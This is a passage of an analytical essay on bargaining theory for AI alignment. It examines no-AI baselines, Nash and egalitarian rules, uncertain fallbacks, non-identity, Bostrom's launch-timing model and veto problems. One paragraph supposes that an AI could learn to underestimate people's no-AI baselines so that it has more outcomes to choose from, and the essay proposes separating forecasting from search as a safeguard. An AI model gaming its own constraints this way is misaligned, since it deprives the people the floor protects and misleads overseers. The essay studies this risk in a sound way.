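The last baseline takes each person's condition today and assumes that it never changes. Used as a floor, it guarantees that nobody will ever be worse off than they are now. It is very attractive because a designer could find out how people are doing by asking them, without imagining another history. But the no-AI baseline covers the whole future people would have without advanced AI, so the two baselines match only until people's conditions in that future start to change.

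Marklund and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which the world is a point on a 48-by-48 grid with one very good square and one very bad one. Past human effort has brought the point fairly close to the good square. Without an AI, people keep moving it closer, one step at a time, though on average they make no progress in one step out of five. Staying in the present position forever is worth about 4.1, and people's further progress adds about 3.7, for a total of 7.8. A course of events unrelated to human preferences, which is roughly what an unaligned AI would bring, is worth 0. An AI that achieved 6 would therefore be better than the frozen present but worse than no AI.

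The numbers come from a toy model that assumes people tend to improve their world. The authors regard the opposite case, in which human activity makes things worse, as contrived, but Omar faces that case. His life is good today and an invasion is coming, so he would be far better off in the frozen present than in a future without AI.

Because people age, the present day and a world without advanced AI are different baselines for everyone. Without advanced AI, Jonas, who is 75, will grow frail and die. If the AI must keep him as well off as he is today, it may have to stop him from aging. For Lina, who is 15, the present-day baseline is too low because it leaves out the adulthood she would have had anyway. Economic growth has a similar effect. At 2 percent a year, incomes double in about 35 years, and at 6 percent they double in about 12. People in poor but fast-growing countries would therefore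 lose a lot if the designer measured from today.

Using the present day as the baseline also protects positions that people were about to lose. Suppose a prime minister is about to lose an election. The AI must keep her in office or give her something she values as much, while her opponent has no claim to the victory he would have won. Similarly, the sushi agent interfered because an ordinary change counted as damage under its baseline.

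The table uses invented numbers to compare Elena, Jonas and Omar under all four baselines. The no-AI world has no chatbots either, so Elena keeps her clients. In the no-action row, competitors' systems take her remaining clients, and the idle AI deters Omar's neighbors. The last column shows whether an outcome that gives each of them 30 would meet the floor.

| Baseline | Elena | Jonas | Omar | Is 30 for each acceptable? |
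|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds advanced AI | 40 | 20 | −10 | No, Elena would lose |
| The AI exists but does nothing | 10 | 20 | 55 | No, Omar would lose |
| An unaligned AI kills everyone | 0 | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| The present, frozen | 25 | 60 | 50 | No, Jonas and Omar would lose |

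## When several no-AI worlds fit the description

A description of the world without advanced AI can fit several worlds that leave people in very different positions. Suppose Ana makes solar panels and Ben owns gas fields, and the AI can again bring about any pair of utilities that sums to at most 100. Two worlds fit the designer's description. In the solar world, batteries become cheap and solar power becomes dominant, so the baseline is (60, 10). In the gas world, batteries stay expensive and the baseline is (10, 60). If the baseline is the disagreement point, the Nash solution is (75, 25) for the solar world and (25, 75) for the gas world.

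### Vagueness, chance and ignorance

One reason two worlds both fit the description may be that it is vague. Suppose a government repealed a battery subsidy in 2020. A world that branches off in 2015 might keep the subsidy, while one that branches off in 2026 has already lost it. If the designer wrote only "no superintelligence", both worlds fit and neither is the right one. Each of the five choices behind a no-AI baseline can leave a gap like this. A more capable AI could list the gaps and work out which ones affect anybody, but there is no correct branch point for it to discover, so someone has to choose one.

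The imagined world may also depend on chance. For example, the subsidy might have depended on an election so close that rain on polling day could change the result. If some physical events are truly random, as many physicists believe, even complete knowledge of the starting conditions gives only probabilities. A more capable AI could calculate these more accurately, but it could not determine which outcome would have occurred.

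Chaos has nearly the same effect without any randomness. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather with 0.506 instead of 0.506127, and the simulated weather soon became completely different. An AI could in principle predict a chaotic process from perfect measurements, but no description of a no-AI world gives the position of every air molecule at the branch point. Tiny differences that the description leaves open can therefore grow into large differences between the worlds that fit it.

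Ignorance is different because there is a fact to discover. Suppose the solar world comes about if a certain battery material works, and nobody has tested it. A more capable AI could simulate the material or run the experiment. Better AI should therefore reduce ignorance much more than chance or vagueness. It will be hard to tell by how much, though, because nobody will ever observe the no-AI world and check the predictions against it, as forecasters do with the weather.

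### Bargaining with two candidate worlds

A designer who can't rule out either world could handle them in several ways.

| How the designer treats the two worlds | Baseline (Ana, Ben) | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the solar world | (60, 10) | (75, 25) |
| Use only the gas world | (10, 60) | (25, 75) |
| Average the two baselines | (35, 35) | (50, 50) |
| Require an improvement on both worlds | (60, 60) | no acceptable outcome |
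| Give each person their lower baseline | (10, 10) | (50, 50) |

Using a single world assumes that one reading of the description is correct. If the designer uses the solar world, Ben can complain that he would have had 75 under the other reading. This complaint is hard to answer when the description is vague, because the designer's choice is the only reason he has 50 fewer points.

Averaging treats the two worlds as possible outcomes of a lottery. If the solar world has probability $p$, Ana ends up with $25 + 50p$. Whether an equal split is fair depends on why there are two worlds. If chance would have decided between them, Ana's life without AI was an even gamble between 60 and 10. She values that gamble at 35, so she gains 15 from the agreement, as Ben does, and neither has a complaint.

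If the cause is ignorance, one of them would have had 60 without the AI and is now 10 points worse off because of it. That person has a good complaint but cannot prove it. If the description is vague, $p$ is not a probability. Setting it at one half is a decision to give the two readings equal weight, and Ana could ask for 0.6 instead, which would give her 5 more points.

The equal split also isn't a Pareto improvement on either world, because Ana does worse than in the solar world and Ben does worse than in the gas world. Unless chance is the reason for having two worlds, a designer who averages them can't promise that nobody will be worse off than without AI, and has to offer a fair compromise between the candidate worlds instead.

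Requiring an improvement on both worlds would keep the promise under every reading. If $b_i^w$ is person $i$'s baseline in world $w$, each person must get at least the highest of these numbers:

$$u_i(x) \geq \max_w \, b_i^w$$

Ana and Ben would each need 60 points, and only 100 exist. Either world alone leaves 30 points to share, but the policy requires giving Ana what she gets in her best world and Ben what he gets in his. The problem gets worse in larger groups. Suppose ten people can share 1,000 points, and each of ten candidate worlds gives a different person 150 and the other nine 60. Each world uses only 690 points, but matching everyone's best world would take 1,500. The policy works only when the candidates are similar. With baselines of (45, 10) and (10, 45), for example, Ana and Ben would each be guaranteed 45, and 10 points would remain.

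Giving each person their lower baseline always leaves room for agreement if at least one of the worlds does. But it guarantees only that nobody will end up worse off than in their worst candidate world, so the people whom the baseline should protect bear all the uncertainty. Ana could object that the designer assumed the gas world for her and the solar world for Ben, a combination that could never occur. This policy gives the same result as averaging in the table only because the example is symmetrical. If Ben had 30 instead of 60 in the gas world, averaging would give (57.5, 42.5), while the lower baselines would still give (50, 50).

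Averaging over the possible worlds seems best when several fit because of chance or ignorance, since probabilities are meaningful in those cases. If the description is vague, it is better to choose one reading before anyone knows whom it favors.

Averaging also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Suppose Ana is 90 percent sure of the solar world and Ben is 90 percent sure of the gas world. Each then expects 55 points without AI. Together they want 110 points, more than any agreement can provide, so they reject every one. If they shared a forecast, whichever it was, they would have 30 points to divide. In a hypothetical bargain, a computer can apply one forecast to everyone. This makes agreement possible but overrides what people believe about their own prospects.

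### Axioms for a changing or uncertain fallback

Economists have proposed conditions, or axioms, for how a bargaining rule should respond when the fallback changes or is uncertain. Write $F_i(S, d)$ for the utility that rule $F$ gives person $i$ when $S$ is the set of achievable outcomes and $d$ is the fallback. *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* examined two conditions for the case where one person's fallback rises from $d_i$ to $d'_i$ and everyone else's stays the same. Disagreement point monotonicity requires that this person not lose:

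$$F_i(S, d') \geq F_i(S, d)$$

The strong version adds that nobody else may gain:

$$F_k(S, d') \leq F_k(S, d) \quad \text{for every other person } k$$

*Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (Bossert, 1994) compares the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules by these conditions. The egalitarian rule gives everyone the same gain over their fallback. All three rules satisfy the basic condition, but in groups of three or more, only the egalitarian rule of the three also satisfies the strong version.

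Nash's rule violates the strong version in the following example. An AI divides its medical research between two diseases, one that Nadia and Pavel have and one that Rosa has. Each person's utility is the percentage of research on their own disease, and everyone's baseline is 0. If $x$ is the percentage spent on Nadia and Pavel's disease, Nash's rule maximizes $x \cdot x \cdot (100 - x)$, which gives $x = 67$. The designer then learns that Nadia lives in a country where she would have had good treatment anyway, and raises her baseline to 50. The rule now maximizes $(x - 50) \cdot x \cdot (100 - x)$, so $x$ rises to 79. Pavel gains 12 points although his baseline has not changed, and Rosa loses 12.

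Pavel would still gain if the designer lowered his baseline by 10 at the same time. Economists call this a transfer paradox, because a person benefits when bargaining power moves from them to somebody else. With a no-AI baseline, people therefore have a stake in each other's estimates. Pavel has a reason to support Nadia if she exaggerates how well she would have done without AI.

Before Nadia's baseline rises, the egalitarian rule would give each disease half of the research. Afterward, everyone gains 25, which leaves Nadia with 75 and Pavel and Rosa with 25 each. This fits Bossert's finding that when one person's fallback rises under this rule, everyone else loses the same amount. But the AI is now spending 75 percent of its research on a disease that Pavel also has. He could have 75 without anyone else losing anything, but he gets only 25 because the rule requires equal gains.

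#### Settling now or waiting

Thomson and Chun (1990), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, studied bargainers who do not yet know their fallback. As Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, explain, the bargainers could settle now on the basis of what they expect or wait until they find out. Disagreement point concavity requires that nobody prefer to wait. If $d$ has probability $\lambda$ and $d'$ has probability $1 - \lambda$, then for every person $i$,

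$$F_i\big(S, \lambda d + (1-\lambda) d'\big) \geq \lambda F_i(S, d) + (1-\lambda) F_i(S, d')$$

In the solar and gas example, Nash's rule only just meets this requirement. Settling now gives (50, 50), and waiting gives an even chance of (75, 25) or (25, 75), which also averages (50, 50).

A curved frontier can break the tie. Suppose Ana and Ben divide a pie. Her utility is her percentage share, and his is ten times the square root of his percentage share, so each can reach 100. Her baseline is 0, and his is equally likely to be 0 or 80.

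| Rule | Settle now (Ana, Ben) | Wait (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (47.3, 72.6) | (42.6, 74.0) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (46.4, 73.2) | (40.2, 76.0) |
| Egalitarian | (38.5, 78.5) | (37.5, 77.5) |

Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, Ben would rather wait and Ana would rather settle. Under the egalitarian rule, both would rather settle, because an average of two achievable outcomes is also achievable. If everyone gains 62 points from one fallback and 13 from the other, a coin toss between those agreements gives everyone an expected gain of 37.5 over the average fallback. Settling under the egalitarian rule does at least as well, since it gives everyone the largest possible equal gain over that average.

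The same reasoning applies to any proportional rule, which keeps people's gains in a fixed ratio, such as two points for Ana for every point for Ben. *Individual disagreement point concavity and the bargaining problem* (Bossert and Peters, 2021) uses a weaker form of concavity to characterize this family of rules.

The choice between settling and waiting is less sharp with a no-AI baseline than in an ordinary negotiation, because nobody will ever learn the true baseline and people can only wait for a better forecast. Concavity still matters, because a rule that violates it gives some people a reason to delay an agreement by demanding further study. Rachmilevitch (2012) also notes in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* that the condition assumes commonly known probabilities. A vague description does not supply them.

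#### Judging by the worst case

Bossert and Peters proposed a test that needs no probabilities. Each person compares their gains from two possible fallbacks and counts only the smaller one. A rule fails if another pair of agreements would raise everyone's smaller gain. They proved that a rule passes exactly when it is efficient and, for any two fallbacks, one of them gives everyone at least as large a gain as the other.

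The same pie could have candidate baselines of (60, 0) and (0, 50). Under Nash's rule, Ana and Ben gain 27 and 37 from the first baseline and 41 and 27 from the second, so each gains at least 27. Under the egalitarian rule, both gain 31 from the first baseline and 32 from the second, so each gains at least 31.

The egalitarian rule thus handles uncertain baselines better on both tests, but it has to compare one person's gains with another's. In Kıbrıs's example of the European Union and a candidate country, doubling the numbers that represent the Union's payoffs changes nobody's preferences but moves the egalitarian tariff from one half to two thirds. Bossert defends such comparisons on the grounds that arbitrators make them all the time when they argue that one group's loss is less serious than another's. But an arbitrator who knows the people involved has a much easier task than a designer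 who has to compare billions of strangers.

A designer who wants to avoid such comparisons can find support for Nash's rule in de Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*. De Clippel proved that it is the only rule that satisfies two conditions, provided that the frontier is smooth when there are more than two people. One is disagreement point convexity, which requires the agreement to stay the same if the fallback moves part of the way toward it:

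$$F\big(S, \pi d + (1-\pi) F(S,d)\big) = F(S,d) \quad \text{for } 0 < \pi < 1$$

Suppose the designer starts from a baseline of (60, 10), reaches an agreement at (75, 25), and then decides that people had an even chance of reaching (75, 25) without AI. The baseline rises to (67.5, 17.5), but the agreement stays at (75, 25).

The other condition is midpoint domination. Let $a^j$ be the outcome that person $j$ would choose if everyone else had to get at least their fallback. Then each of the $n$ people must get at least their average over these choices:

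$$F_i(S,d) \geq \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} u_i(a^j)$$

This average is the random-dictator lottery in Dalrymple's clarified proposal. So under de Clippel's conditions, using Nash's rule to bargain directly from the no-AI baseline gives everyone at least as much as they would expect from that lottery.

Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, used axioms about uncertain fallbacks to derive a single family of rules for two people that includes both Nash's rule and the egalitarian rule. A more radical option is to stop looking for the right no-AI world. Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2011), in *Bargaining with endogenous disagreement*, studied bargaining problems that come with no fallback, and their rule selects one together with the agreement. But a fallback chosen this way would not represent how Ana or Ben would have fared without AI.

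### People who would exist in only one world

All these rules need a baseline for every person, but fewer people will have one as time passes. AI affects when people have children, so over the decades the worlds with and without it will have fewer and fewer people in common.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit called the resulting difficulty the non-identity problem. In one of his examples, a society uses up its resources instead of conserving them. Living standards rise for a while and are then much lower for centuries. The policy also changes who is born, so the people living in those later centuries would never have existed under conservation. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say the policy made any of them worse off.

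An AI could satisfy a no-AI floor in the same way. "At least as well off as without AI" has no clear meaning for a child born in 2080 in the world with AI, who might never have existed without it. If the designer gives never existing a utility of 0, the floor guarantees the child only a life that is no worse than never existing.

But applying this evenly would rule out every outcome. Suppose someone would have been born in 2080 in the no-AI world and had a good life worth 60. If the AI's arrival means they never exist, they get 0, which is below their baseline. Any AI that affects when people have children does this to millions of possible people. The designer would have to leave these possible people out and explain why existing counts as a gain for some people when never existing doesn't count as a loss for others.

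The simplest solution is to count only people alive when the AI launches. If the imagined world also branches off at that moment, all of these people exist in both worlds and have a baseline.

The drawback is that people born after the launch have no guarantee of their own. About 130 million children are born each year, so after 40 years more than 5 billion people would lack one. A child born two years after the launch would not have the protection given to a brother or sister born the day before it.

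Living people's preferences would partly make up for this. If the AI made life miserable for Lina's future children, she could rank that outcome below her baseline. But few people care as much about those who will live in 2300, so an AI that followed living people's preferences could still choose something like Parfit's depletion.

Another approach is to compare positions in society rather than particular people. The worst-off tenth of those born in 2080 with AI would have to do at least as well as the worst-off tenth of those born that year without it, and likewise for every other tenth. Parfit similarly suggested that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived.

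This would protect later generations, but it requires comparing different people's lives, which Nash's rule avoids. It also needs a different justification, because the moral argument for a no-AI floor was that nobody should harm people without their consent, and people who would otherwise never have existed have not been harmed in that sense. A designer who believes that better lives make the future better could still add this comparison for later generations and keep the individual floor for everyone alive at the launch.

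### Who estimates the baseline

People gain when others overestimate how well they would have done without AI. Small exaggerations work better when the baseline is the disagreement point than when it is only a floor. If Ben's baseline is 10, Ana could get 60 by claiming a baseline of 30 when the baseline is the disagreement point. She would have to claim 60 if it were only a floor and the AI would otherwise choose an equal split.

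Asking people about their own prospects does not work well. Suppose Ana's baseline is either 10 or 40 and only she knows which, and the same is true of Ben's. If the AI accepted whatever they told it and used Nash's rule, both would claim 40, and the result would always be (50, 50) regardless of their true baselines.

van Damme and Lang (2022), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, proved that other rules have the same problem. They considered two people who bargain along a straight frontier, where every combination of private fallbacks is possible and an agreement could always make both better off. If a rule always produces an efficient agreement and gives nobody a reason to lie, each person's expected utility must be the same whatever their fallback is. To reward people for truly having better fallbacks, a rule would sometimes have to waste possible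 gains, for example by letting the negotiation fail.

The theorem does not cover the solar and gas worlds, because Ana and Ben cannot both have a baseline of 60, even if both claim it. The theorem also assumes that people know their own fallbacks, and nobody knows exactly how they would have done without AI. An AI would have to estimate baselines from evidence such as job records, medical histories and economic forecasts. That would help, but people with a stake in the outcome produce much of the evidence.

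The market in forest carbon credits shows how far such estimates can go wrong. A conservation project earns one credit for each ton of carbon dioxide it keeps out of the air by preventing deforestation, and companies buy the credits to offset their emissions. The number of credits depends on a baseline, the amount of forest that would have disappeared without the project. Developers prepare these baselines under the rules of a certification body, and a higher baseline gives them more credits to sell.

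Thales West and colleagues tested the baselines at 26 project sites in six countries in a 2023 study in *Science*. For each site they constructed a synthetic control, a combination of similar areas without a project, weighted so that their combined earlier deforestation closely matched the site's. They then compared deforestation at the site and in its control after the project began, and found that most projects had not significantly reduced it. For 18 projects with enough data, the developers' baselines implied up to 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimated that only 5.4 million, about 6 percent, represented real reductions in emissions.

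The study does not show how much of the gap was deliberate. A baseline drawn from past deforestation can also be too high because crop prices fell or a government changed its policy. Edward Mitchard and colleagues argued in a rebuttal that unsuitable data, poorly matched comparison areas and calculation errors had biased the results against the projects. If they are right, the true share is higher than 6 percent. The dispute shows that experts can disagree widely about what would have happened to a single forest, even after the fact and with similar forests nearby for comparison.

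A no-AI baseline would be much harder to check. There is no second Earth without advanced AI, and countries that use little AI still feel its effects through trade, prices and politics. The parties would also want different estimates. An AI company, like a forest project, benefits from a low baseline, because its product looks better if life without it would have been bad. Low baselines also leave the company more outcomes to choose from. Individuals and governments want their own baselines to be high, but a government can hire economists to argue for a high estimate, while Steve, who has no influence over the AI project, can't.

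The AI may be an interested party. If it has to find the outcome that best serves some goal without leaving anyone below $b_i$, lower estimates of $b_i$ give it more options. A system trained to do well at this task could learn to underestimate what people would have had. The designer should therefore separate the forecasting from the search for an outcome and fix the baselines before the search begins.

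Two further precautions would limit manipulation by people. The designer could use one forecasting model for everyone, so that nobody could commission a favorable one. The designer could also rely on records from before anyone knew the estimates would matter. The model would still make mistakes, and some people would get a baseline that was too low. They couldn't prove it, but they could at least check that the designer had used the same method for everyone else.

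## Whether the guarantee is too weak

A no-AI floor gives much more protection to people who would do well without AI than to people who would do badly. Suppose Tomas has a cancer that will kill him within a year unless an advanced AI finds a cure. If the AI finds one and gives it to everyone except Tomas, he dies when he would have died without the AI, so the outcome meets his floor. The outcome would also meet his floor if the AI cured him on condition that he work for its owner for the rest of his life, as long as he preferred that to dying. A bargaining rule that picks only efficient outcomes would give him the cure if that left nobody else worse off, but the floor gives him no claim to a cure that costs somebody else a dollar.

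Extreme poverty raises the same problem on a larger scale. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. If they would have been just as poor without AI, an AI could multiply the world's income by 100, give them none of the gain and still meet the floor. Some of them would have escaped poverty without AI, as more than a billion people have since 1990, so their floors would be higher.

Mina lives under a dictatorship that would outlast her if nobody built advanced AI, so almost any government would satisfy her floor, including the one she has. The dictator's floor is much higher, because an uncorrected baseline protects the power he would have kept.

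### What a floor leaves open

Suppose an AI lets Ana and Ben share 1,000 units, and each would have had 1 without it. The floor permits (999, 1) as well as (500, 500). It even permits (1, 1), in which the AI benefits nobody. The floor guarantees each of them 1 unit, and the other 998 could go to either. It protects a smaller share of the total as the AI becomes able to produce more.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates in *Better Futures* how much can depend on what happens above a minimum. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and its future if it survives will be worth 10 percent of the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would raise the expected value of the future by 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would raise it by 72 points, 36 times as much. The numbers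 are only illustrative, and a floor for each person is a stronger requirement than survival. But a floor set at life without AI could similarly leave most of the possible benefits unassigned.

### How existing inequality carries over

Using the baseline as the disagreement point would rule out (999, 1), because Nash's rule would give Ana and Ben 500 each. But it would also carry any inequality in the baseline into the agreement. Suppose Victoria would have 300 units without AI, Samuel would have 10, and the AI lets them share 1,000. If their utilities are proportional to their resources, they split the gain of 690 equally, which leaves Victoria with 645 and Samuel with 355. She still has 290 units more than he does, although he now has more than half as much as she does, up from a thirtieth.

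With a million units to share, a lead of 290 would hardly matter. But most people value an additional unit less when they already have a lot. Economists often represent this by assuming that every doubling of a person's resources is worth the same to them. If $v$ and $s$ are the amounts that Victoria and Samuel receive, Nash's rule then maximizes

$$\ln\left(\frac{v}{300}\right) \times \ln\left(\frac{s}{10}\right)$$

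| Units to share | Utility proportional to resources (Victoria, Samuel) | Every doubling worth the same (Victoria, Samuel) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | (645, 355) | (769, 231) |
| 1,000,000 | (500,145, 499,855) | (584,000, 416,000) |

Samuel's first doubling takes only 10 units and Victoria's takes 300. He therefore reaches a large gain quickly, and after that the product of their gains rises faster if more units go to her. Even when the AI produces thousands of times more than they would have had between them, she gets 58 percent of it because she would have been richer without the AI.

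### How bad the future without AI might be

Tomas's situation is less unusual than it seems, because nearly everyone alive today would die within a century without advanced AI. About 170,000 people die every day. Catastrophes unrelated to AI add to the danger. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects within a century. He put the chance at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. His estimates for all dangers other than AI add up to about 9 percent, or roughly 0.1 percent a year. These are one person's judgments, but they suggest that ordinary causes of death threaten most individuals far more than global catastrophes do.

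Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighed ordinary deaths against the risk that superintelligence would kill everyone. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and counts only the interests of people alive today. On average, they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, they could expect another 1,400 years. Let $x$ be the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone. Launching it raises life expectancy if

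$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true whenever $x$ is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The same calculation shows how little a floor on expected utility might protect people. If people's utilities were the years they had left, an AI with a 95 percent chance of killing everyone would meet the floor of anybody with less than 70 years to live, so only the young would have grounds to refuse. Tomas, who has a year left, would accept a risk of 99.9 percent. A floor that applied to every possible result would rule out the gamble, because most of the people the AI killed would have lived longer without it.

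Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make superintelligence safer. If people wait $t$ years and the risk at launch is then $p(t)$, their life expectancy is

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\,\big(1-p(t)\big)\,\frac{1}{m_1}$$

Here $m_0$ is the annual death rate before the launch, 1 in 40, and $m_1$ is the rate afterward, 1 in 1,400. The first part of the formula is the number of years people can expect to live during the wait. The second multiplies their chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years they could then expect to live. The table gives the best wait when safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, except that later rows no longer count every year equally.

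| Assumption | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People discount the future by 3 percent a year | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after the launch is also twice as good | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Additional good years also matter less to people who already have many | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

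Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they fully deploy it, since they could then study the system itself. The best timing also depends on the person, and people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose. They also tend to have the lowest no-AI baselines, so a guarantee that only keeps each person's expected outcome from falling below their baseline would let an AI expose them to the greatest risks.

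The model probably overstates the harm of short waits. It assumes that 2.5 percent of people would die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, because most people are not yet old. With 0.8 percent in the formula, the eight-month wait in the first row becomes about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since today's population would die faster as it aged, but the correct figure is still much longer than eight months.

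The no-AI future could also be better than the main calculation assumes. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter pointed out that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to slow aging without superintelligence, though he acknowledges that such a breakthrough could justify waiting as long as 50 years. The breakthrough would also raise nearly everyone's no-AI baseline.

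Other critics objected to what the model counts. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Another commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 percent initial risk that fell by 10 percent a year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years, and these people could still expect about 1,000 years of life. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that earlier generations who reasoned as the model does would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out. Bostrom answered that the paper explores one moral perspective, which might be part of a more complete view, and does not by itself support any policy.

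In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also criticizes Bostrom for ignoring consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more.

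These objections are convincing against 97 percent as a limit on acceptable risk. A floor that used people's own rankings would take account of their hopes for their children and for humanity, and would rule out most such gambles. But the objections do not raise the floor when an AI works well. One commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. A floor based on lifespan would permit this if everyone else still had their usual 40, because nobody's life would be shorter than without AI.

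### Animals, future people and digital minds

The floor guarantees nothing to those left out of the bargain. Arbital proposes extrapolating only the wishes of living people. One reason for leaving out animals is that, if they had more knowledge and intelligence, they might want terrible things, such as to rule over other animals and make them suffer. Another is that animals can't protest or withdraw their political support. Young children and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI can't do so either, but Arbital includes them, partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. That reason applies at least as well to people not yet born.

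Arbital expects a small minority who care strongly about animals to be able to protect them, because few other people would gain much from hurting them. Suppose 100 people are bargaining. Ending factory farming would increase the gain of each person who cares strongly about it by half and reduce everyone else's gain by 1 percent. If three people cared, the product of everyone's gains would change by a factor of

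$$1.5^3 \times 0.99^{97} \approx 1.27$$

so Nash's rule would end factory farming. If only two cared, the factor would be 0.84 and the farms would stay.

Weak concern can also be effective if many people share it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that people may spend heavily on a goal they care about only slightly if others who share it will do the same. For example, suppose each of 1,000 people values a dollar spent on animals as much as one cent spent on themselves. Nobody would give a dollar alone, but if everyone gave one, each would get ten dollars' worth of benefit, so a bargain could include these donations.

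The floor itself does little for animals. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, and would probably continue to without AI. Someone who hates factory farming therefore can't reject an outcome just because it keeps the farms, since the baseline world has them too. Digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers, would probably not exist in a world without advanced AI. If an AI created millions of them and made them suffer, a bargainer could reject that outcome as worse than the baseline, but only if they cared more about that suffering than about everything else the AI offered. The floor might therefore protect digital minds better than animals.

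Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that the AI should extrapolate the wishes of sentient non-humans too. Inclusion would help a farmed chicken very little if it were guaranteed only to be no worse off than its baseline, which is a short life in a crowded shed. It would also need a share of the gains. A digital mind would have no life in a world without advanced AI, so the designer would have to invent a baseline for it.

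Relying on human concern could also fail badly. Arbital considers a case where 90 percent of people, even after extrapolation, would want a world where they could create and hurt artificial people. It suggests giving the AI project's contributors a vote on the result, based on their extrapolated wishes. If they rejected it, the AI would repeat the calculation without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would disregard others if given unchecked power. The contributors would then vote again, and a second rejection would shut the AI down. This could protect digital minds only if the contributors cared about them, and it gives the contributors a power nobody else has.

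### Adding to the floor or raising it

A defender of the floor can reply that it was never meant to divide the gains. Dalrymple used it to stop fanatics from hurting people, and left the division to Nash's rule and a lottery. The moral argument for the floor supports only a ban on harm, so someone who accepts nothing more has no grounds to object to (999, 1). This is a good reply to the criticism that the floor is not a complete theory of fairness. But it does not help Tomas, who needs a cure more than protection from harm. It also means that a promise to leave nobody worse off gives people no reason to expect any benefit.

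A designer could add a sharing rule. An equal split of 1,000 units would give Samuel 500 instead of 231 and still leave Victoria well above the 300 she would have had without AI. When an AI produces large gains, a generous sharing rule can therefore leave every bargainer much better off than they would have been without AI. But the designer has to decide what people should share equally, such as money, years of life or satisfied preferences, and the bargain was meant to avoid imposing that kind of judgment. A rule for sharing among the bargainers also does nothing for animals or digital minds that have no part in the bargain.

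Raising the floor would help Tomas more directly, but a higher floor gives people grounds to reject more outcomes. This is a small problem if they care only about their own resources. Victoria's and Samuel's baselines add up to 310 units, so the designer could guarantee each of them 300 more and still have 90 left to divide. The problem is much greater if people care about how others live. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that whatever a powerful AI does will make things worse for somebody in a large group. If that is right, no outcome meets even the existing floor.

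The designer could instead guarantee only basic needs, such as food, medical care and physical safety. Every permitted outcome would then include a cure for Tomas if the AI had found one, and nobody else would have a higher floor. But a fanatic who considered Tomas a heretic might rank every outcome in which Tomas recovered below a world without AI. The AI could not then both cure Tomas and respect the fanatic's floor.

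## Whether the baseline lets too many people veto too much

The fanatic's power to block Tomas's cure is a veto. Anyone in the bargain can remove an outcome from the acceptable set by ranking it below the no-AI baseline, and they don't have to give a good reason. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that with billions of people in the bargain, no outcome would remain acceptable to everyone.

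### Two people are enough

Cederborg made the argument with an example about two people. Bob believes that an AI powerful enough to decide humanity's future has a duty to punish heretics. He considers an AI that neglects this duty unethical, and he would rather have no AI than a future that an unethical AI decides, however much he gained from it himself. Dave, a heretic in Bob's eyes, would rather have no AI than suffer the punishment. The argument has three premises:

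1. Every outcome the AI could bring about either includes the punishment that Bob demands for Dave or does not.
2. Bob ranks every outcome without that punishment below a world without AI.
3. Dave ranks every outcome with that punishment below a world without AI.
4. Therefore, every outcome leaves Bob or Dave below the baseline, and the acceptable set is empty.

To put this formally, let $X$ again be the set of outcomes that the AI could achieve, and let $P$ be those in which it punishes Dave as Bob demands. Premises 2 and 3 are then

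$$u_{\text{Bob}}(x) < b_{\text{Bob}} \;\text{ for every } x \notin P, \qquad u_{\text{Dave}}(x) < b_{\text{Dave}} \;\text{ for every } x \in P$$

No outcome is acceptable to both Bob and Dave, because Bob accepts only outcomes inside $P$ and Dave accepts only outcomes outside it. The proof requires no assumptions about the other 8 billion people.

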